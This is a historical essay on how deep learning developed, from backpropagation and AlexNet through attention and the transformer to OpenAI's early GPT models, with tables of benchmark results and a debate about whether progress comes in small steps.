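Engineers outside AI already had most of the solution. Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus, which gives how much an early quantity affects a later one by multiplying the effects of the steps in between. Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), traces this use of the rule to work on control systems by Kelley in 1960 and Bryson in 1961. In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient general version, with computer code, in a master's thesis that did not mention neural networks.

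Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, did have neural networks in mind. A perceptron's units are either on or off, so a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, and the chain rule can't show how to adjust the weight. Werbos wanted units whose output varied smoothly. In 1970 or 1971 he took the idea to Minsky, who was not interested. Minsky still remembered the visit when Olazaran interviewed him almost twenty years later, and he called the idea "certainly trivial" and complained that the method needed about 100,000 repetitions and tended to get stuck. Werbos's thesis committee did not think the work was enough for a doctorate, so he applied his method to a political forecasting model instead.

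In the mid-1980s, David Parker in the United States, Yann LeCun in France, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, working together, all developed similar techniques, apparently independently. The trio's version, published in 1986, was the one that caught on. It kept the perceptron's layered structure but let every layer learn. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Hinton, who thought their real contribution was to show that a network would learn its own description of each word as a set of features. This finding interested psychologists first and AI researchers later.

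Papert told Olazaran that anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. If so, the field's bad reputation probably explains why backpropagation took so long to reach neural networks, since slow computers do not. But Papert had a motive for making the method sound obvious, and Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive.

### Reading digits

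Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 gave later networks their structure. The neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found "simple" cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to a feature such as an edge in one particular place, and "complex" cells that respond to it anywhere in a wider area. Fukushima alternated layers of units that behaved in these two ways, but he did not train them with backpropagation. Yann LeCun combined this layered structure with backpropagation at Bell Labs in 1989, in a network that learned to read postcodes using a set of 9,298 handwritten digits.

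LeCun's network is built around *convolution*, in which a small grid of weights slides over the image to detect the same feature everywhere. A grid of 5 by 5 weights fits into an image of 28 by 28 pixels in 576 positions. With convolution, the 576 units that cover those positions share 25 weights. If each unit had its own connection to every pixel, they would need about 450,000 weights, and the network would have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place.

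Banks were using LeCun's system by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10 per cent of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But neural networks did badly on larger and more complex images. They also faced competition from a new method, the *support vector machine*, which separates two categories by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Training one is like rolling a ball into a bowl, because there is a single lowest point and the procedure is sure to find it. (Mathematicians call such a problem convex.) A neural network's error can have many low points, and training may stop in a poor one. Support vector machines also did better on handwritten digits, the task that had best shown what backpropagation could do, and Hinton recalled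 that machine learning researchers "really lost interest".

One computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that neural networks then went through "a colossal winter" from 1995 to 2007, when only five laboratories in the world could get them to work. Conferences rejected LeCun's papers. When LeCun was a guest professor at the researcher's laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept a small group going with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. When the main machine learning conference rejected their papers in 2007, they held their own event nearby and drove people to it. LeCun gave a talk there called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

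The results from this period were better than the stories suggest. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues set a record on MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digits, with a convolutional network that misclassified 0.40 per cent of the digits. They made extra training examples by slightly distorting the existing ones.

### Graphics chips

Nvidia designed its graphics chips, or GPUs, for video games. A game has to calculate the colours of many parts of the screen at once, so a GPU contains hundreds of small processors working in parallel. Backpropagation also divides into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Researchers ran neural networks on GPUs as early as 2005, but they had to express every calculation as a drawing operation. CUDA, which Nvidia announced in 2006 and released the next year, let them write ordinary programs for the chips.

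Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, returned to the plainest kind of network, without convolution. They made it large and trained it on distorted digits, using a graphics card that ran it about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The best network got 35 of the 10,000 test digits wrong, a new record. Training it took almost five days and would have taken about six months on an ordinary processor. They suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms.

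A year later Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, did the same for convolutional networks, cutting the training time of large ones from months to days. They considered *max-pooling* their biggest change to LeCun's design. This method, which they took from another group's 2010 paper, shrinks the image between layers by keeping only the strongest response in each small area. Their network set records on two tests of object recognition and matched their own record on digits. The same laboratory also won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011, with about half the error rate of human volunteers. These tests used small images, though. CIFAR-10, the hardest of the three in the paper, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories.

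### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet with him. They entered it in the 2012 round of a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Each program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It could make five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if all five were wrong.

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with eight layers, 650,000 units and 60 million weights, compared with seven layers and 60,000 weights in LeCun's 1998 document reader. They trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, made for gamers, going through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. The network was too big for the memory of one card, so Krizhevsky put half on each and let the halves exchange results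 only at certain layers.

| Entry | Error |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, average of five networks | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, with two more networks trained on extra ImageNet data | 15.3% |

AlexNet's official winning error rate in 2012 was 15.3 per cent, but 16.4 per cent is the fairer comparison because the version that achieved it used only the contest's own data. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the established methods had stopped improving. A trained human got 5.1 per cent wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

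Hardly any of the ingredients were new.

| Ingredient | Origin | Role in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Fukushima, then LeCun | Reused the same few weights across the image |
| ReLU, a unit that replaces negative sums with zero | Nair and Hinton, 2010 | Made training several times faster |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Hinton's group, 2012 | Kept units from relying on particular partners |
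| Data augmentation, or altered copies of images | Simard's and Cireşan's work on digits, among others | Multiplied the training images by 2,048, though the copies were very alike |
| Graphics chips | Video games | Cut the training time to days |
| CUDA | Nvidia, for scientific computing | Made the chips easy to program |
| Photographs | The web, through image search | Supplied the examples |
| Labels | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks | Supplied the right answers |

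Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested some of their refinements by removing them. The larger network that the second card allowed had cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, balancing neighbouring units by another 1.2, and a change to the pooling by 0.3. Even if these gains add up, they total less than 3 points, while a single AlexNet beat the runner-up by 8. Most of the lead must have come from the basic combination of a deep convolutional network, many photographs and enough computing power to train the network on them.

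### Why the parts did little alone

Larger networks, more data and faster computers each brought little benefit without the other two. A large network trained on few examples memorises them and then fails on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that this happened even with 1.2 million photographs unless they used dropout and data augmentation. A small network has too few weights to benefit from a million photographs. Training a large network on that many photographs was impractical on computers that would have taken years to do it.

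In 2011, ImageNet, CUDA and neural networks all looked disappointing. Support vector machines had won the first two ImageNet contests, with only a slight improvement in the second, and the number of entrants had fallen. Downloads of CUDA had been declining since 2009. In the researcher's story about LeCun's visit, LeCun said he had a ten-layer network, and his hosts replied that it worked no better than the last one. He answered that there wasn't enough data, and both he and his hosts were probably right.

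The components behind AlexNet were each useful before anyone combined them. Graphics chips were already good for games, Mechanical Turk for odd jobs and convolutional networks for reading cheques. This is how small-step progress can produce a part long before anybody needs it for the final result. One reader of Understanding AI went too far in concluding that the sceptics had been correct all along because the components did not work until someone combined them.

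### Whether compute set the date

Karpathy argues in his essay *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that computing infrastructure has limited the field for decades. He could not think of any single thing that would have made AlexNet happen ten years earlier.

A rough calculation supports him. Training AlexNet took the equivalent of about eleven days on a single graphics card. Cireşan's 2010 card was 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. At that ratio, training AlexNet on the processor would have taken well over a year. Cireşan and colleagues also estimated that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried neural networks on MNIST in the 1990s, so the job would have taken about 24 years then. Dividing the work among many machines was difficult because they spent too long exchanging data. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for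 faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

But AlexNet also needed the photographs in ImageNet, which came out only in 2009. By 2019, researchers had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. If they had found some of those savings in the 1990s, slower machines would have been enough. The kind of hardware mattered as well as its speed. Neural networks happened to suit chips that already existed for games, which people now call winning the hardware lottery.

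Suitable graphics cards, CUDA and ImageNet were all available by the beginning of 2011, and AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in the autumn of 2012. Compute and data therefore explain quite well why a result like AlexNet's did not come in 2000, but not why a neural network was ready to use them or why ImageNet existed.

### The people who bet on it

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007, as a new professor at Princeton. An earlier collection of hers had 9,000 images, and she now wanted pictures of every common kind of object. A mentor told her she had "taken this idea way too far". She first planned to pay students to check the images, but she and Jia Deng, a graduate student, calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using workers on Mechanical Turk cut the time to two years, and three people checked each of the 14 million images. A conference accepted her paper in 2009, but only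 as a poster. By the second ImageNet contest, Li was wondering whether she had been wrong to pursue such a large collection.

ImageNet was a directed project, and Li changed her method when the first one proved too slow. Small steps probably would not have produced it, since most of her colleagues saw no use for so much data. But Li was trying to build a collection of images and was not thinking about neural networks, and she was incredulous when one won her contest.

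Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also made a deliberate bet by spending heavily on CUDA, which he expected scientists to want for work such as weather simulation. By the end of 2008 Nvidia's shares had fallen by 70 per cent. In 2009 Hinton told a conference of a thousand machine learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards. He then asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

Hinton is the only one of the three who was aiming at anything like AlexNet. He worked at four institutions between 1976 and 1986 and stayed with neural networks whether or not they were in fashion. If he and his allies had chosen methods by their scores, they would have moved to support vector machines in the 1990s, as much of their field did. The small-step account does not fit those years well. A better model is Stanley and Lehman's maze, where the path to the exit at first leads away from it.

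Lenat was as stubborn about Cyc as Hinton was about neural networks, so stubbornness alone does not explain Hinton's success. Hinton had some evidence that Lenat lacked, because neural networks were reading cheques and setting occasional records on shared tests. But Hinton had no staged plan and could not have said when the hardware would be good enough.

### Whether AlexNet broke the trend

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures AlexNet's improvement in years of earlier progress. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and another year at that rate would have brought it to 23.4 per cent. AlexNet's error was 16.4 per cent, 7 points lower, which put it about three years ahead of the trend. Cutting the error from 50 to 49 per cent is much easier than cutting it from 2 to 1, so AI Impacts also tried two scales that give more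 weight to gains at low error rates. AlexNet was four years ahead when measured by the logarithm of the error, and six years ahead when measured by one divided by the error. All three results are below the ten years AI Impacts was looking for.

AI Impacts acknowledges that two earlier contests are too few to show the shape of a trend. The first method depends entirely on the 2.4-point difference between the winners' error rates in those contests. If the 2011 winner had got 27 per cent wrong instead of 25.8, the same calculation would put AlexNet nearly eight years ahead. AlexNet was clearly a jump on this benchmark, but nobody can say with confidence how large. Anyone who had followed Cireşan's results on smaller images would have found it less surprising.

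### How the participants told the story

Cardon and colleagues begin their history with a French researcher's partly inaccurate account of the day Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence. The researcher said that Hinton had locked up a young man who knew nothing about computer vision until he got the network to work, and that the great names of the field were "floored". But Krizhevsky's 2009 master's thesis was about recognising small images, and it was the source of the CIFAR-10 test that Cireşan used. The researcher also remembered AlexNet as having 100 million weights, when it had 60 million.

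In the same account, Li asked LeCun whether these models were really so different from his own of the 1980s, and LeCun answered that they were "exactly the same". Metz writes that he stood up and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point". Both remarks suited LeCun, who had invented the design, but he was right that the design was the same and that the results marked a turning point.

Schmidhuber's histories give more space to the work of the 1960s and 1970s and to the contests that neural networks won before AlexNet. They are a useful corrective, but he was a co-author of Cireşan's papers. (His *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013) starts in 1962 and mentions that he was conceived that year.)

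The losers of an argument also revise its history. Olazaran argued in 1996 that researchers in rule-based AI had needed the story that a proof ended neural network research to justify their position, and that the story changed once neural networks revived. By 1988 Papert was pointing out that more than half of *Perceptrons* described what perceptrons could do. In his essay *One AI or Many?* he complained that the standard history cast him in a "romantic story".

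Olazaran goes further in his 1991 thesis, arguing that technical superiority is decided by a scientific controversy and so cannot settle it. This fits 1969, when the two schools shared no test and each could choose which problems counted. It fits 2012 much less well, because the organisers of the ImageNet contest kept the right answers secret and a method that few people in the room liked had won by ten points.

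Citation counts complicate the story of the long winter. Cardon and colleagues found that neural networks had overtaken rule-based AI in citations by the mid-1990s, just as the winter described by their interviewee was beginning. By then neural networks were competing with support vector machines, and rule-based AI was also in decline.

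## Machine translation and the transformer, 2014 to 2017

AlexNet was an old design that suddenly scored much better. The *transformer*, the network design behind current language models such as GPT, is a harder test of the small-step account because many people call the design itself a leap. Researchers at Google published it in June 2017 as a method for translating between languages. They had removed recurrence, the word-by-word reading that most of the best translation networks relied on. But an even sharper change in translation had begun in 2014, when neural networks started to displace programs that worked in a completely different way.

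### Neural networks take over translation

The standard translation programs of 2013 were *phrase-based*. Each had a large table of short phrases and their likely translations, compiled automatically from documents available in both languages. Separate components handled tasks such as checking that the output read naturally. Engineers tuned the components one by one. Some had begun to add a neural network as another component, to score the phrase pairs or to pick the best of several finished translations.

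*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used neural networks for the entire translation. Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, was by then at Google. The networks were *recurrent*, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running memory after each. Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sentences because backpropagation must work back through every update, and the error signal tends to fade or explode on the way. The *LSTM*, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, reduces this problem with learned gates that control how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Sutskever and colleagues trained one LSTM to turn an English sentence into 8,000 numbers and another to write a French sentence from those numbers.

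They tested the system on the English-to-French task from WMT, a yearly translation contest. The usual score, BLEU, measures how closely a program's word sequences match those in a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One pair of LSTMs | 30.6 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| Five pairs of LSTMs combined | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with LSTMs helping to choose among its candidates | 36.5 |
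| Best system in the 2014 contest | 37.0 |

In 2014, a researcher who cared only about the translation score would have kept the phrase table and added a neural network to it. The purely neural system was promising partly because nobody had refined it yet. For example, feeding in the English words in reverse order raised one network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues could not fully explain the gain, but thought it helped that the first English words now came right before the first French ones.

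Within two years neural translation was clearly ahead of phrase-based translation. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that human raters comparing Chinese-to-English translations gave Google's phrase-based system an average of 3.69, its new neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64. Google said the new system cut translation errors by more than 60 per cent on major language pairs. For Chinese, that figure is how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. In the 2016 WMT contest, neural systems significantly beat phrase-based ones in eight of the nine language directions where they competed, according to *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017).

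### Attention

In Sutskever's system, the second LSTM had to work from 8,000 numbers whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this kind of fixed-length summary was a bottleneck. They kept a separate set of numbers for each word of the source sentence. Before writing each French word, their system scored all the English words for relevance and took a weighted average of their numbers. This mechanism, called *attention*, was trained by backpropagation along with the rest of the system.

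Alex Graves had used something similar in 2013 to generate handwriting, but his version could only move forwards along the text. Translation often has to change word order. In French, for example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne".

One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention translated this as "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated it correctly. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. A phrase-based program scored well above that, at 33.3, but the network's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network scored 36.2 and the phrase-based program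 scored 35.6.

### A worked example

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer on a simpler version of the same mechanism:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network represents each word as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists, called the *query*, the *key* and the *value*. A word's query is compared with the keys of other words to determine how relevant they are to it, and a word's value is the information it passes on. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, with one row per word. Kᵀ is K with its rows turned into columns, so QKᵀ holds a score for every pairing of a query with a key. Each score is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The length of a key is d. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and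 divides each result by their total to get positive weights that add up to one.

In a simplified example, the network processes "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired" using only three of the other words. The query for "it" is (1, 1, 0, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Word | Key | Value | Query × key | Divided by √d | Weight after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 2, 0, 1) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 |
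| slept | (1, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 10) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 |
| because | (0, 0, 1, 2) | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5), or about (7.1, 2.9). The new description of "it" therefore comes mostly from "cat".

Without the division by √d, "cat" would have received a weight of 0.867. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, and softmax then gives almost all the weight to one word. Small changes to the scores would barely affect the result, so backpropagation would produce only small corrections. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this explained earlier researchers' poor results with unscaled scores and long keys.

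### Parts that already existed

Bahdanau and colleagues' system used the English words to produce each French word. *Self-attention* relates each word to other words in the same sentence, as with "it" above. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (Cheng, Dong and Lapata, 2016) added self-attention to an LSTM because a single running memory was too small for long texts. In a one-layer network, this reduced *perplexity*, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better, from 115 to 108.

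A few months later, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues removed the LSTM altogether in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016), so the computer could process all the words at once. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They argued that matching words is often enough. If a long sentence mentions that Bob cannot sleep, a program can conclude "Bob is awake" by matching "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". Their network was right 86.3 per cent of the time, the same as the best version from Cheng and colleagues, with about a ninth of the weights. Adding self-attention raised this to 86.8 per cent. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author, later proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in the project that produced the transformer.

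The transformer also needed many layers, and image researchers had found that adding layers could make a network less accurate. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two ordinary networks on ImageNet, allowing one guess per image. The 18-layer network got 27.9 per cent of the images wrong, and the 34-layer network got 28.5 per cent wrong. The deeper network did worse even on its training images, so memorisation was not the cause. The team then added the input of each small group of layers to its output, so that the group computes F(x) + x and has to learn only the correction, F(x). These *residual connections* reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0 per cent.

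*Normalisation* dealt with another training problem. When the weights in one layer change, the sums reaching the next layer can shift a great deal, which slows learning. A 2015 method called batch normalisation rescales each unit's sums using their average and spread across a batch of examples. This is awkward for recurrent networks because sentences differ in length. In *Layer Normalization*, Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) instead calculated the average and spread across all the units in a layer, using one example at a time. They were thinking mainly of recurrent networks, but the transformer uses their method too. In *The Path to AI*, Fleuret lists normalisation, residual connections, better starting weights and better rules for the units as four elements that made extremely deep networks possible.

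The remaining part was a training procedure called Adam. Basic training uses the same step size for every weight. The earlier method Adagrad gave each weight its own step size, but the steps kept shrinking until learning almost stopped. According to *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016), two groups independently fixed this at about the same time by giving less importance to older measurements. Hinton presented one fix, RMSprop, in a lecture for his online course and never published it as a paper. In *Adam* (2014), Kingma and Ba combined this approach with a running average of the direction each weight had been moving. They said their method typically needed little tuning. Translation researchers adopted these improvements as they appeared. Sutskever and colleagues used basic training, Bahdanau and colleagues used Adadelta, a close relative of RMSprop, and Vaswani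 and colleagues used Adam.

### Why removing recurrence helped

An LSTM must process a sentence one word at a time, because each step needs the memory from the step before. This leaves much of a graphics chip's capacity for parallel work unused. When Sutskever and colleagues spread their LSTMs over eight chips, training ran only 3.7 times as fast as on one.

In self-attention, every query, key and value in a layer depends only on the layer below, so the computer can calculate them for all the words at once. QKᵀ is then a single matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do fast. A longer sentence takes more arithmetic but no more steps in sequence. Information from the first word also reaches the fiftieth in one step instead of passing through 49 updates.

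The drawback is that self-attention compares every word with every other. For a sentence of n words, each represented by d numbers, a self-attention layer needs roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d². With d at 512 and a sentence of 50 words, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for recurrence. With 5,000 words, self-attention needs about ten times as many operations as recurrence.

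During training, the network can also predict all the words of a translation in parallel, because the correct translation is already available. A mask hides the later words from each position. In use, the network still produces one word at a time, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

Without recurrence, the network also has no information about word order. *Attention*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this "order blindness". Vaswani and colleagues solved it by adding sine and cosine values to the numbers representing each word to mark its position. Their standard network had six layers for processing the input sentence and six for producing the translation. Each layer ran eight attention calculations, called *heads*, in parallel so that they could pick up different relationships between words.

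Other groups were also trying to get rid of recurrence. Two translation systems, ByteNet and ConvS2S, replaced it with convolution, a method used in image recognition, to process all the words in parallel. But they needed more steps to connect words that were farther apart.

### What the transformer achieved

Vaswani and colleagues trained their networks on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The standard network took 12 hours and a larger one took three and a half days.

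| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Compute for German (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system, one network | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, one network | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| MoE, a network with many specialised parts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S, several networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
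| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On German, the standard transformer beat every earlier system with about a third as much compute as the one that used the least. The French results were less decisive. The standard transformer scored below all the other systems in the table. The paper gives the large transformer's score as 41.8 in two places and 41.0 in another, and the lower figure would put it behind the combined ConvS2S networks. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the compute figures by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed for each chip.

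"Attention Is All You Need" also reports experiments that changed parts of the standard network to see how much each mattered. These experiments used a different set of German sentences, on which the unmodified network scored 25.8.

| Change | Effect on BLEU |
|---|---|
| Two layers instead of six | −2.1 |
| No dropout | −1.2 |
| One attention head instead of eight | −0.9 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | −0.7 |
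| 32 attention heads | −0.4 |
| Learned position markers instead of sine and cosine | −0.1 |

No single refinement explains the transformer's lead. But none of these experiments restored recurrence or removed the residual connections or normalisation, so they do not measure the effect of replacing recurrence with attention, the change that made the paper famous.

The German scores provide a rough check on whether the transformer was a sudden jump. The best single-network score listed in "Attention Is All You Need" rose from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.0 in January 2017, and the transformer reached 28.4 in June. A straight line through the first two scores would have reached about 27.7 by June, less than a point below the transformer. Two scores are a weak basis for a trend, as they were for AlexNet, but they show no sign of a jump worth many years of progress.

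### How new the design was

A specialist who knew the papers of 2014 to 2016 could have rebuilt the transformer from a fairly short list of changes: stack layers of self-attention, divide each into heads, scale the scores, mark the positions, and add residual connections and normalisation. By that test the design was continuous with earlier work. It was still new by Arthur's definition, which depends on whether a principle is new to its purpose. Parikh and colleagues had used attention without recurrence for a simpler task, but nobody had yet built a translation system entirely on attention.

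The transformer's parts had also proved useful soon after they were invented. A network with residual connections won the 2015 ImageNet contest, and the first paper on attention showed that it improved translation. Nobody had to defend these ideas through a long period of poor results, as Hinton had to defend neural networks. Despite its reputation as a breakthrough, the transformer is therefore a better example of small-step progress than AlexNet.

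The work at Google was still deliberate, a small project aimed at better translation. Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to test this. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, Noam Shazeer proposed scaling the attention scores and using multiple attention heads, and Niki Parmar tried "countless model variants". The team mentioned images, audio and video as future applications, but nobody set out a route to a general-purpose chatbot.

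### The argument between Ruthenis and Kwa

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis posted *A Bear Case* on LessWrong, an online forum, predicting that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach human-level general intelligence. When a reader replied that gradual changes to language models might still get there, Ruthenis argued that small changes add up to something new only where every intermediate stage works. Evolution can produce new organisms this way by altering genes, and training can produce new programs by altering weights. But technology, Ruthenis wrote, has no such common material to alter, and "we didn't invent the airplane by incrementally iterating on carriages". Ruthenis's example from AI was the change from fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, to transformers.

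Thomas Kwa answered that this change had taken many steps, including LSTMs and residual connections, and that at most the move from LSTMs to transformers could count as a single step. Kwa added that a graph of language models' perplexity over time shows "basically no discontinuity" when transformers arrive. The slope may have changed, but that could be due to a switch between two ways of measuring. Kwa thought transformers mattered because they made better use of the compute that people were about to buy. Another commenter thought that even the move from LSTMs was not a single step, since attention was already three years old and self-attention also predated transformers.

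The papers from 2014 to 2017 support Kwa and the other commenter on the transformer. Ruthenis then made a stronger argument, that the best technology for a job often does not descend from the previous best. Cars, for example, replaced horses but were not developed by improving them. Ruthenis expects general intelligence to come likewise from a line of research that is out of favour today.

Kwa accepted that a technology from a different lineage often takes over, but pointed out that performance can still improve smoothly when it does. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses, and the first mechanical refrigerators were poor. Kwa thought only rockets, among the examples they discussed, had brought a real jump. Ruthenis suggested that smooth transitions happen because a new approach usually starts out much worse than the old one, and people improve it as a prototype and adopt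 it widely as soon as it is slightly better. Performance then rises smoothly on a graph even though the design has changed completely.

Neural translation is the best example of this in recent AI, and the commenter who had defended the history of attention cited it in Ruthenis's favour. Nobody could have arrived at an LSTM by improving a phrase table. Bahdanau and colleagues called their approach a "radical departure" from earlier uses of neural networks in translation. Yet in 2014 the best purely neural system scored between an ordinary phrase-based program and the best phrase-based one, and neural systems took a clear lead only later.

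Even so, neural translation owed more to the old methods than cars did to horses. Researchers had already made neural networks useful inside phrase-based programs. They trained and tested the new systems on the same texts as the old ones and scored them with the same metric, BLEU. Attention is a neural version of *alignment*, the matching of words between two languages, which had long been central to statistical translation. Neural networks were also no longer neglected in 2014, two years after AlexNet, though they were still new to translation. The case therefore supports Ruthenis's claim about a change of lineage much more than the prediction that the winner will come from a neglected field.

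Kwa thought there was about an even chance that another big change in architecture would alter only the slope of progress. Ruthenis replied that the original disagreement was about designs, and that how smoothly performance would rise was a separate question.

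## Language models from GPT to reasoning models and agents

The Google team that built the transformer wanted to improve translation. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded in December 2015, soon took the design much further in pursuit of general intelligence. OpenAI's record is a good test of how much planning went into language models, because it published its goals before it had the results.

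### The goals of 2016

In June 2016 OpenAI (2016) set out four technical goals over the names of Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| One measure of how well an agent achieves its user's aims in games, robotics and language | OpenAI released a large collection of test environments, Universe, in December 2016 and later dropped it |
| An off-the-shelf robot that does basic housework | A robot hand manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019; OpenAI then disbanded the team |
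| An agent that carries out complex tasks described in words and asks when they are unclear | ChatGPT in 2022 and working agents from 2025 |
| A single agent that can play a wide variety of games | A program beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019 but could play only that game |

The language goal came closest to success. OpenAI wanted an agent that could hold a conversation, understand a whole document and follow complex instructions, which fairly describes today's assistants. But OpenAI expected to need "new learning algorithms and paradigms", and in its goals it did not mention the method that worked, which was to train one large network to continue ordinary text.

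OpenAI also wrote that its projects had "shared cores", so progress on one would probably help the others, and it did. Its researchers published a training procedure called PPO in 2017 and used it for both Dota 2 and the robot hand. PPO later helped turn a language model into an assistant.

### The network that learned sentiment

A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label the data the way Li's workers labeled images for ImageNet.

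Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM with 4,096 units for a month on four graphics cards to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then used the values of those units to judge whether sentences from film reviews were favourable. The judgements were correct for 91.8 per cent of the sentences in a standard test, against 90.2 per cent for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. Almost all of the useful information was in one unit. On a second set of film reviews, that unit alone gave the right answer 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

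Most of the ingredients already existed. The type of LSTM dated from 2016, Adam was an existing training procedure, and Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had shown in 2015 that training on raw text first could help a network with a later task. Radford and colleagues added a much larger body of text, chosen to resemble the task. They wrote in OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) that they were "very surprised" that predicting characters had produced a concept of sentiment. They suggested trying more varied text, networks that work on several timescales, and predicting the next frame of a video.

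They wanted several timescales because the LSTM did poorly on long documents. They suspected that it struggled to remember information over hundreds or thousands of characters. Two months later, Google published a translation network that largely avoided this problem.

### GPT and GPT-2

In June 2018 OpenAI replaced the LSTM with a transformer of about 100 million weights and called the result GPT. The network first learned to predict the text of a few thousand books, which took a month on eight graphics chips. OpenAI then *fine-tuned* it, training it a little more on labelled examples of each task. OpenAI acknowledged Dai and Le's work and two more recent systems, ULMFiT and ELMo, that also learned from raw text first. The main novelty was that one transformer could handle many kinds of task with hardly any changes.

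GPT beat the best earlier result on 12 of the 15 scores that OpenAI listed. It scored 59.0 on a reading comprehension test, where the previous best was 53.3. But it scored 91.3 on sentences from film reviews, slightly less than the sentiment network, so a researcher interested only in sentiment would have had little reason to switch to GPT.

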